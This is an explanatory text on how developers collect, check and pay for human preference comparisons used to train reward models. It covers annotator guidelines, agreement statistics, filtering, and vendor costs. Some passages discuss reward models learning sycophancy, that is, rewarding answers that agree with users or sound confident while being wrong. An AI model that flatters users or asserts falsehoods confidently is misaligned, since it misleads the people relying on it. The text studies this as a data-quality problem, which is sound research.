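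Although the annotators came from several countries, 57% of those who worked on general prompts were in the United States and 17% were in the United Kingdom. A reward model trained on their comparisons therefore mostly reflects what people in those two countries consider a good everyday answer. The code group was more spread out, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

OpenAI used a small group of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. It chose them partly for how well their rankings and their judgements of sensitive text agreed with its researchers', and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A small group is easier to hold to one standard, but its members' habits have more influence on the model. HelpSteer3 limits the influence of any one person by having three to five people label each pair independently, which also makes it possible to discard outlying labels.

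Even with shared guidelines, Scale AI's annotators most often called one response "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether this reflects how the vendors trained their annotators or the easier multilingual prompts. A developer who uses strength of preference in training should check for such differences before combining data from different vendors.

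### What the guidelines say

Some developers leave "helpful" undefined. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of an early dataset, for which the company largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions. This records what people like without imposing a definition of helpfulness on them. But if one annotator puts accuracy first and another puts clarity first, their labels can conflict without showing the reason.

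Under HelpSteer3's several pages of guidelines, annotators score each of two responses from 1 to 5 for correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness, and then compare them. A perfectly helpful response is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". It is accurate and contains nothing unnecessary. If the request is impossible, it explains why and gives useful context. Annotators may search the web to check facts but may not use language-model tools, because their labels might then reflect a chatbot's preferences.

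OpenAI's published instructions for InstructGPT are the ones for its final evaluation, which put truthfulness before helpfulness, unlike those for labelling the training data.

| | InstructGPT, final evaluation | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Usually outweigh helpfulness, unless the error is slight, the response is much more helpful and the stakes are low | Come after following the request; the overall effect of the errors matters, not their number |
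| Clarity | Counts towards helpfulness | Comes after correctness and completeness |
| Length | Long or rambling answers are less helpful | Only breaks ties, but irrelevant padding counts against clarity |
| Tone | Kindness and respect count towards harmlessness | Has no score of its own; unwarranted changes of style count against clarity |
| False premises | The response should correct them | Annotators should generally prefer the response that addresses them |
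| Medical, legal or financial advice | The exception for slight errors does not apply | Annotators skip the prompt |

HelpSteer3's order puts doing what the user asked ahead of accuracy, but its worked example shows that falsehoods still count against a response. The user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first, despite its two errors, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

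InstructGPT's instructions treat truthfulness and helpfulness as separate qualities to weigh against each other, so they need an exception for slight errors. HelpSteer3 makes accuracy part of helpfulness and has annotators judge how much each error matters to the request. This is simpler to apply, but the guidelines have no rule for high-stakes requests, because annotators flag medical, legal and financial requests instead of rating the responses. A developer who used the guidelines for a medical assistant would have to add such a rule.

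### A sample guideline and a difficult pair

A small team could begin with something like this:

1. Work out what the person is trying to do. If you cannot tell, skip the pair.
2. Look up or calculate any fact that the person would act on. Do not ask a chatbot.
3. Prefer the response that would leave the person better off if they followed it. A serious error in the main answer outweighs any advantage in clarity, detail or tone. An error that would not change what the person does is a minor fault.
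4. Where health, safety, law or money is at stake, treat every factual error as serious.
5. If the responses are equally accurate and complete, prefer the clearer one, and then the shorter one. Do not give credit for flattery or for agreeing with the person.
6. Choose "much better", "better" or "slightly better". If both responses would mislead the person, choose "neither".
7. Write one sentence naming the difference that decided your choice.

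Suppose a cook writes, "My cake recipe serves 8 and uses a 20 cm round tin. I need to serve 12. What should I change?" Response 1 is "Multiply all the ingredients by 1.5." Response 2 is "Multiply all the ingredients by 1.5 and use a 25 cm round tin, which holds exactly 1.5 times as much. Start checking the cake at the original baking time."

Everything in Response 1 is true, but a cook who follows it will put 50% more batter in the old tin, and it may overflow. Response 2 contains a false statement. At the same depth, a tin's capacity grows with the square of its diameter, so a 25 cm tin holds (25/20)², or about 1.56, times as much as a 20 cm tin. An annotator who prefers the response with no errors will choose Response 1. Under rule 3, Response 2 is better, because the mistake makes the cake only about 4% shallower. InstructGPT's exception for slight errors and HelpSteer3's emphasis on completeness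 also favor Response 2.

Now suppose Response 2 recommends a 30 cm tin because 20 × 1.5 = 30. That tin holds 2.25 times as much, so the cake would be only two-thirds as deep and could dry out before the original baking time is up. Response 1 is now arguably better, since a cook may notice that the tin is too full but has no reason to doubt a confident recommendation. The two versions of Response 2 look equally plausible, and only an annotator who does the calculation in rule 2 can tell which is right. The guideline therefore works only if annotators have time to do that calculation.

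### Rankings, ratings and ties

A rating scores one response by itself, while a ranking puts two or more in order. Lambert reports that developers usually train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information. People seem to agree more easily on rankings. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), crowdworkers agreed on 57.3% of direct comparisons and 44.2% of individual scores, although raw percentages favour whichever format offers fewer options.

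Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both helpfulness ratings and direct preferences for the same pairs of responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Deriving comparisons from the ratings would have lost those preferences.

Even so, both formats produced about equally good reward models. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% and the one trained on the direction of preference alone scored 91.5%. Multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of preference raised the second score to 92.7%, while subtracting a margin, as described in the last section, made no difference overall. Training on ratings first and then on weighted rankings reached 93.7%.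 NVIDIA's researchers have since stopped relying on this test, because the best models score above 95% and the format of some responses reveals which is correct. The small differences between methods are therefore uncertain, but strength of preference is probably worth recording because it takes only one extra click.

HelpSteer3's annotators used a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. HelpSteer2 used the same scale, and Wang and colleagues explain that they left out ties so that annotators would have to choose a response and look harder at small differences. InstructGPT's annotators were encouraged to mark ties, but the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training.

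A forced choice can produce unstable labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". The sample is only 75 judgements, and because the study allowed ties, some participants may have switched to a tie rather than to the other response.

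Forcing a choice does less harm when several annotators label each pair, because they tend to split when the responses are equal, and their average preference comes out near zero. HelpSteer2 excluded such pairs, 22% of the total, from training. A team that can afford only one label per pair lacks this safeguard and would do better to allow ties.

HelpSteer3 also tells annotators to rate the shorter response slightly better when they consider two responses tied. This counteracts the common preference for long answers. But if everyone follows the rule, annotators no longer split over equal responses, and the dataset records a unanimous preference for the shorter one even though they all considered the two tied.

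The option "neither response is valid" lets an annotator who knows the conversion reject both 200 °C and 250 °C. Wang and colleagues remove a pair if even one annotator chooses this option. The guidelines reserve it for egregious failures, so pairs of mediocre responses stay in the data.

### Written reasons

HelpSteer3's annotators write a justification of 10 to 50 words for every comparison. They may not use lists or vague statements, and they must state in the first sentence which response is better and by how much. In the dataset from Zhang and colleagues, 44% of annotations include an explanation.

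Annotators' written reasons have so far been disappointing as training data, although they would seem to supply what the last section found missing from a bare label. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write the annotators' reasons before naming the winner. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0%. They caution that they had just 6,600 examples, written in free form, and that more structured reasons might work better.

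Annotators' reasons are more useful for checking whether they follow the guidelines. In HelpSteer3, about 49% of justifications contain words related to correctness, and the figure is 62% for science. About 31% mention length or detail, which is a lot for a criterion that should only break ties. Some of those annotators may have meant that a detailed response was more complete, so a developer would need to read a sample before rewriting the instructions.

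### Conversations with several turns

HelpSteer3 prompts average 3.5 conversation turns, and annotators compare two versions of only the final reply. Wang and colleagues did not want text written by ChatGPT in their data, even as context, so they had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier replies and kept the user's messages.

The resulting conversation can be unnatural. If ChatGPT gave the cook only 180 °C, the cook's next message might be "And with the fan on?" If the replacement reply already includes the fan setting, the cook seems not to have read it. The researchers looked through about a hundred conversations and found that such problems were rare. They also suggest that some awkward conversations may make a model better at handling confused users.

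The alternative is to have annotators talk to the model, choose between two replies at each turn and continue from the one they prefer. Anthropic used this kind of interface in its early RLHF work. This method produces natural, on-policy conversations with a label at every turn, but the developer has to keep a model running while annotators work. Lambert warns that splitting one long conversation into many training examples can bias the data unless developers do it carefully.

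Guidelines for conversations also need to cover clarifying questions. HelpSteer3's guidelines allow annotators to assume that the conversation will continue, so a reply that asks a cook whether the oven has a fan can be rated above one that guesses. Without that instruction, annotators might favour whichever reply looks more complete.

### Whether the person who asked should judge the answers

In a live conversation, the annotator is both the user and the judge. Lambert asks whether different people should fill these roles to avoid rewarding sycophancy, a question he credits to John Schulman, lead author of the PPO paper.

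The person who asked a question is well placed to judge the answers because they know what they wanted. InstructGPT's annotators had to infer this from customers' prompts and skip the ones they could not understand. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer in each pair written using personal information about them and the other without it. A language model with access to the same information predicted their choices only 59.6% of the time, and automatic judges favoured the personalised answers much more often than the users did. Human outsiders might have done better, but the study shows that a judge can easily misread what someone else would find helpful.

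ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer, which collects preference data from many people at almost no cost. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that nobody checks the quality of these choices. It proposes taking the two responses from different models and using the pattern of each user's choices to estimate how attentive that user is.

People like to hear that they are right, which can bias their comparisons. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less so. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers act as the user, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where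 real users vote on answers to their own prompts. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, for which Zhang and colleagues recruited annotators across five countries to study differences in values.

Much of this agreement was appropriate. When users made correct factual claims, which a model should agree with, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. More worryingly, when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These differences are consistent with people judging badly when their own conduct is in question, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison does not prove that separating the two roles would help.

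A reasonable policy is to let the person who asked judge most answers, and to add a second judge when the prompt contains a claim that could be wrong or asks for an opinion of the user's own work or behaviour. If a cook writes, "350 °F is 200 °C, isn't it?", a second judge who did not make the mistake can check the conversion. The cook can add a note on what the answer is for, so the second judge does not have to guess.

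## Checking whether the labels can be trusted

A second judge can catch an error in one comparison, such as a wrong oven temperature, but a developer with 40,000 comparisons cannot check them all this way. Developers usually have several people label the same pairs instead and measure how often they agree. *Raw agreement* is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. It overstates how reliable the labels are, because two people choosing by coin toss would still agree on about half the pairs.

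*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If there are two options and both annotators choose each half the time, chance agreement is 50%.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the choices of Anthropic's researchers with those of its crowdworkers on about 320 pairs. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time. If the two choices are equally likely, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.63 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.26, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

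Anthropic kept the crowdworkers who wrote well and held varied conversations, hoping they would also judge well, but it did not select them for the accuracy of their labels. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One would expect this if many of the crowdworkers' errors were random, because training on thousands of labels averages out random errors.

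Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two automated annotators judged whether each response left a claimant out entirely. They agreed on 97% of responses, yet kappa was only 0.60. Such omissions were rare, so the annotators would have agreed about 92.5% of the time by chance. A developer who asks annotators to flag something rare, such as an invented quotation, should expect a similar result.

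HelpSteer3's scale runs from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). A disagreement between −1 and +1 is much less serious than one between −3 and +3, so NVIDIA uses a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings. Weighted figures are not directly comparable with the 0.26 above.

### Random errors and shared errors

Kappa measures whether labels agree, but annotators can agree on the wrong label. How much their errors matter depends on whether those errors are random or shared.

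Suppose annotators prefer "About 180 °C" (A) to the conversion formula (B) 80% of the time, but 20% of the labels then flip at random because people are tired or click the wrong button. The share of labels that favour A falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. *Users as Annotators* expresses this kind of error as:

observed preference = 1/2 + η × (true preference − 1/2)

η is the annotator's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who tosses a coin to 1 for someone who makes no random errors. Flipping 20% of labels corresponds to an η of 0.6. As long as η is above zero, the observed preference moves towards 50% but never crosses it, so A stays ahead of B.

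The gap between the scores of A and B shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, which weakens training. If the same flips affect comparisons between A and the polished wrong answer (C), training with β = 1 raises A's share of responses from 30% to 47%, instead of the 61% reached with clean labels. The share of correct answers rises from 80% to 83%, instead of 86%. Lowering β to about 0.55 would restore nearly all of the lost gain, but developers seldom know the error rate well enough to choose β this way. They also need almost three times as many labels to establish, with the same confidence, that people prefer A to B.

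Having several people label each pair reduces random errors. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right 34% of the time and exactly two are right 44% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With five annotators, this rises to 84%.

When most annotators share a mistake, repetition makes the result worse. Suppose each has only a 40% chance of noticing that 200 °C is wrong:

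| Chance that each annotator is right | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% |

Collecting more labels of this kind only measures the mistake more precisely. The reward model then ranks C above A, which affects accuracy in the way described earlier for annotators who miss the error.

Good averages can also hide shared mistakes. Suppose every annotator labels the same 70% of pairs correctly and mislabels the other 30% by missing the same errors. Each person is right 70% of the time, as in the first row, but the majority is also right only 70% of the time, however many people vote. Kappa is 1 because the annotators always agree.

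Anthropic's early data contain a likely example of a shared error. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, although they could have found this out by clicking on them. Their instructions said that "lying isn't helpful", but Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

### How HelpSteer3 filters disagreement

Each HelpSteer3 pair had three to five labels, and Wang and colleagues kept the three closest to each other. They dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded to get the final label.

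Wang and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer2-Preference, which used the same filter. If the labels are −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3. These span 4 points, so the filter discards the pair. With labels of −3, 2, 2 and 3, it would discard only the −3 and keep the pair, with Response 2 marked "better".

This works well if the −3 came from someone who misread the scale. But suppose Response 1 is "About 180 °C", Response 2 is the polished answer with 200 °C, and the −3 came from the only annotator who looked up the conversion. The filter then discards the only correct label and keeps three that agree almost perfectly.

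With five labels, the filter never drops a pair for disagreement. The scale has no midpoint, so at least three of the five labels must favour the same response, and labels favouring the same response can differ by at most 2 points. For example, labels of −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3 produce a clear preference for Response 2, even though two of the five people thought Response 1 was much better.

HelpSteer3's weighted kappa is 0.890 after filtering, ranging from 0.857 for the multilingual pairs to 0.897 for code. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter, but the figures for HelpSteer2-Preference suggest that the filter accounts for much of the agreement. The raw labels in that dataset had a kappa of 0.489, and filtering raised it without changing any individual label. Keeping the three closest labels for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs whose labels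 still disagreed too much raised kappa to 0.843, and dropping pairs with an average label near zero raised it to 0.878.

A high kappa after filtering is weak evidence by itself. If three annotators chose at random among the six options, the filter would drop 72% of the pairs, and the remaining labels would still have a weighted kappa of about 0.8. HelpSteer2-Preference's raw kappa of 0.489 shows that its annotators were not guessing. Anyone who publishes a filtered kappa should also give the raw kappa and the share of labels and pairs removed.

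The same problem affects later checks on the released data. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) took HelpSteer3 pairs with three labels, set one label aside, and checked whether it favoured the same response as the other two when those two agreed. It did so 96% of the time when the other two preferences were weak and 100% when they were stronger. But the filter guarantees the 100% figure, because if two annotators favour Response 2 and one of them chose "better" or "much better", a third label within 2 points has to favour Response 2 as well. Khorasani and colleagues warn that the figure does not imply universal agreement.

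Better supervision can also raise agreement, but published figures rarely separate its effect from the effect of filtering. Kappa for the original helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024) rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor introduced automated checks and at least two human reviews of each annotation. The vendor and the researchers also excluded about half of all annotations at various stages.

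### Disagreement that is not an error

People often disagree because they want different things, but a filter treats their disagreement as a fault in the data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the individual annotations for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including HelpSteer2 annotations that the published version left out. On 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference.

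The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, and some had more than one. Length contributed to 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting to 32%, and a prompt with more than one reasonable reading to 22%. Errors in a response contributed to 24%. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Annotators may disagree about which answer is better and both be right about what they would want.

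Majority voting hides such divisions. If 60% of people prefer the short answer, a reward model trained on every label scores it about 0.4 points higher than the longer one. Training only on the majority's choice makes the preference look unanimous, and the gap can grow much larger. Keeping every label may not be enough to fix this. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models produced about as large a gap on divided pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on all the individual labels. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response was better at identifying the divided pairs.

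Some disagreement between annotators comes from their instructions. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, annotators disagreed so much about whether answers were harmless that the researchers could not use a large portion of the rankings. The researchers traced this to overly simple criteria, and agreement rose by about 15% after they changed the criteria. Filtering out the disputed pairs would not have fixed the instructions.

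Developers do better to read the annotators' written reasons before deleting a disputed pair. If the annotators disagree about a fact, someone can look it up. If they read the prompt differently, the developers can clarify the guidelines or drop the pair. If they disagree about taste, the individual labels are worth keeping.

### Errors in confident answers

For accuracy, the most damaging error that annotators share is missing falsehoods in answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked the errors in each answer. The researchers also marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rate.

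The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, although this may partly be because better answers sound more assured.

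These crowdworkers were paying attention. In a related experiment with the same kind of recruits, the researchers sometimes included an answer to a different question, and people rated it below the real answer more than 97% of the time. But they also rated these misplaced answers as less factually accurate, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression of an answer seems to have influenced their judgement of its facts.

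Hosking and colleagues accept that their markings are not strictly unbiased, and they collected error marks and ratings, not choices between two responses. More recent research suggests that the problem persists in newer models. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-suggested labels showed a weak tendency to under-report errors, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Neither study tested annotators who compare two answers, so the evidence for preference data is indirect.

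### Annotators who contradict themselves

Annotators also disagree with their own earlier judgements. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels do not record a preference, because the annotator had none and answered only because the form required it. In one dataset, the same annotator rated a chatbot's greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

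In their second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. Some requests had the same meaning but different wording. When the same person rated both versions, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

The researchers then tested whether inconsistent annotators change the outcome of a vote. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with a random selection of their ratings. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority vote for 18.6% of prompts.

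According to the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% appears to combine the two. If so, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped about 11%, which is still a lot given that the prompts and the voting rule stayed the same.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. The more consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, but the measure of consistency may partly explain this. Annotators count as consistent if they rate every request about a theme as equally harmful, but may not if they carefully separate mild requests from serious ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

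The result also concerns ratings of harm, which depend heavily on people's values. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. Most cooks who prefer an answer of 180 °C to a formula today would prefer it again next week. Choices between two competent poems are less certain to be stable, and developers can check by asking the same people twice.

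### A checking routine

A small team can start with a qualification test that uses pairs like those in the project. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how confidently texts present scientific findings, admitted people who matched the majority's choice on at least four of five examples. With two options per question, someone guessing would pass such a test 19% of the time, but would get at least nine out of ten right only 1% of the time. Scoring the test against answers the team has verified is also safer, because a test scored against the majority admits people who share the majority's mistakes. In the 2025 study of overconfident models, the researchers had 15 candidates in each language label 15 texts and kept the six who came closest to the researchers' own labels.

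Once work begins, the team should mix in pairs with known answers, and some of these need to be hard. A pair in which one response answers the wrong question will expose an annotator who is not reading, but Hosking's crowdworkers passed that test and still missed factual errors. The cake question from the last section, with its confident recommendation of a 30 cm tin, is more useful. A handful of items is not enough to judge a person fairly. An annotator who is right 80% of the time will score between 13 and 19 out of 20 about 95% of the time, so a single low score is a reason to read more of that person's work before dismissing them.

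Having annotators label some pairs twice reveals random errors, even when nobody knows the right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person and estimate that a 5% repetition rate adds about 5% to the cost of annotation. If an annotator has a firm preference on every pair but flips 10% of labels at random, their two labels for a pair will match 82% of the time. If they flip 20%, the labels will match 68% of the time. Repeats don't reveal consistent misunderstandings of the guidelines, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "detailed".

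The team should also randomise which response comes first and swap the order in some of the repeats. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether people favoured whatever they read last or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses. Random order removes this ambiguity and turns a preference for the second position into random error, since each response is equally likely to come second. Swapping the order lets the team count how often annotators contradict themselves by picking "Response 2" both times.

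Finally, an expert should judge a sample of the labeled pairs without first seeing the labels. The sample should include unanimous pairs as well as disputed ones, because the annotators may all have missed the same error. Confident answers with checkable facts deserve extra attention. When the expert disagrees with a label, they should note whether the cause was a missed fact, a misreading of the guidelines or a difference in taste, since only the first two call for correction. If the expert checks 100 randomly chosen unanimous pairs and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 1,200 wrong labels in 40,000 such pairs.

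## What human comparisons cost

Extra annotators, repeated pairs and expert checks make labels more reliable but more expensive. Published prices for one comparison start at 10 cents, while a project that uses specialists can easily spend $25 on each one. Much of the difference comes from what each price includes.

The main cost is usually annotators' pay:

pay per pair = hourly rate × hours per label × number of annotators

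Expert annotators cost more per hour, and difficult questions take longer to judge. The developer may also pay for reviewers, a data vendor's margin, and its own staff, who write the guidelines and inspect the results. If the developer discards 2,000 of the 10,000 comparisons it paid for, each remaining one costs 25% more.

### What the published prices include

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled the pairs over about nine months, spending between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay. The responses came from existing public datasets, and annotators could use language models to check facts, which saved time.

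Paying $0.70 for five minutes comes to $8.40 an hour, which would be low in the United States. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. At that rate, five minutes costs $1.25.

Cheap labels can also be slow to collect. Liu and colleagues give a sample budget in which $50,000 buys 100,000 human labels at $0.50 each. The Skywork team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and at that pace, 100,000 would take 33 to 50 weeks.

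Banerjee and colleagues inferred the figure of $1.30 for crowdwork from a 2022 dataset. They divided its crowdworker cost, at least $60,000, by the number of samples, which was between 39,000 and 45,000 depending on the count. This gave $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, and they used the low end. The figure covers only crowdworkers' pay. It is a rough guide to the price of one comparison, because each sample was a whole conversation in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers.

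The estimate of $1.30 per pair is probably too low for a dataset like HelpSteer3, to which Banerjee and colleagues also apply it. HelpSteer3 has at least three annotators per pair, and each writes a justification. Split three ways, $1.30 is 43 cents per person, which pays for less than two minutes of work at $15 an hour.

Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, which has to cover the vendor's recruitment, management and profit as well as annotators' pay. He does not say how many comparisons the contract supplies. Each would cost $5 if it supplied 100,000, or $50 if it supplied 10,000. The buyer also has to pay for its own staff and computing.

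### Two budgets for 10,000 comparisons

At $1.30 each, 10,000 comparisons cost $13,000. If three specialists earning $50 an hour each spend ten minutes judging a pair, that pair takes half an hour of paid time and costs $25. At that rate, 10,000 pairs cost $250,000.

At $15 an hour, $1.30 pays for a little over five minutes of one person's time. The second budget is about 19 times the first because the specialists spend almost six times as long on each pair in total, and their hourly rate is more than three times as high.

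Neither budget includes overheads. The table adds some to the specialists' budget, using illustrative assumptions.

| Cost | Amount added | Running total | Per usable comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, ten minutes each | $250,000 | $250,000 | $25 |
| One reviewer, six minutes per pair | $50,000 | $300,000 | $30 |
| Vendor margin, one-third of the price | $150,000 | $450,000 | $45 |
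| Replacing one weekly batch in six | $90,000 | $540,000 | $54 |
| Replacing 10% of the remaining pairs | $60,000 | $600,000 | $60 |
| Two of the developer's staff for three months | $100,000 | $700,000 | $70 |

The margin is based on Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors and that its gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The 10% discard rate matches the share of pairs that HelpSteer2-Preference dropped because annotators' labels differed too much. The staff cost assumes $200,000 a year per person, including benefits. A developer who negotiates free replacements for faulty batches would spend less, and one who hires annotators directly would avoid the margin but have to do the vendor's work.

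Developers can also reserve specialists for the questions that need them, as NVIDIA did for science and code. Using specialists for 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs and crowdworkers for the rest costs $36,700 before overheads. Using three crowdworkers for every pair costs about the same, $39,000, but helps little on questions where most crowdworkers miss the same error.

### Whether $50 an hour is realistic

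Job adverts suggest that $50 an hour is plausible for some specialists but low for many in the United States. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the hourly rates that data companies advertise. On 4 December 2026, the median for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90. At that rate, the specialists' budget would rise from $250,000 to $450,000 before overheads.

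Rates vary widely even within a profession, partly because of where companies hire. Across all countries, company medians ranged from $30 to $110 for software, $20 to $141 for law, and $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, the same 10,000 comparisons would cost $2 million.

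These are advertised rates, and companies may pay less, offer few hours or hire nobody. The jobs also include writing answers and designing tests, which may pay better than comparing two responses. Figures on actual earnings from Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI, suggest that the highest rates are unusual. ForkLog reports that about 20% of Labelbox's contractors earn more than $90 an hour, and nearly 10% earn more than $120.

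### What a vendor contract involves

Even buyers who can pay may have to wait for annotators. Lambert writes that vendors favour large budgets and well-known customers, and that buyers may have to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. The Information reports that Anthropic has tried many data start-ups and that its individual teams or researchers often make their own agreements with them, while OpenAI has a central team to manage its data vendors.

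In Lambert's example, a smaller contract lasts six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. They use the early batches to find where annotators have misunderstood the instructions, and the buyer often discards much of this data. The buyer hopes the new comparisons will improve the model by week four or five.

Before the first delivery, the buyer needs a working training pipeline and a way to measure the results. Otherwise it cannot tell the vendor what to change in time. Lambert describes how a team new to human preference data may reach the last weeks of the contract without a clear improvement and have to keep collecting comparisons from a model it doesn't trust. A developer in that position would probably learn more from a pilot of a few hundred pairs than from a larger contract.

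According to Lambert, some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. He also warns that default terms often forbid the buyer to release the "artifacts" openly, which could cover the dataset and perhaps models trained on it. A developer of open models should therefore negotiate permission before signing, because the vendor is in a much stronger position afterwards.

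### Why developers have to buy comparisons again

Preference data becomes less useful as the model changes. Training on comparisons between an old model's responses teaches the new model to avoid mistakes it may no longer make, and those comparisons may contain no examples of its new mistakes. The reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy's responses drift from those the reward model was trained on.

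A second round of labeling can be less productive than the first. For the cook's question, two responses chosen at random from the starting policy differ in kind 62% of the time, but only 27% of the time after training with good labels and β = 0.5. A second batch of random pairs would cost as much to label as the first but contain fewer than half as many comparisons between different kinds of answer. Screening out near-identical pairs before annotators see them avoids most of this waste.

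Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, which Lambert cites as an example of repeated collection. Buying 10,000 new comparisons for each of 14 stages would cost $182,000 at the crowdwork price and $3.5 million at the specialist price, before overheads. This expense is one reason developers turn to AI labels, which Banerjee and colleagues price at one or two cents per comparison, including the cost of generating the responses.

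Other parts of the investment last longer. A developer can reuse prompts and guidelines with a new model, and experienced annotators need less training. Lambert notes that human-written demonstrations don't have to come from the current model. Old comparisons may still help a weaker model get started, as Sun and colleagues found with Zephyr.

### What leading laboratories spend

Mercor's financial documents are some of the best evidence of what laboratories spend. The Information reports that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that (roughly $560 million) came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

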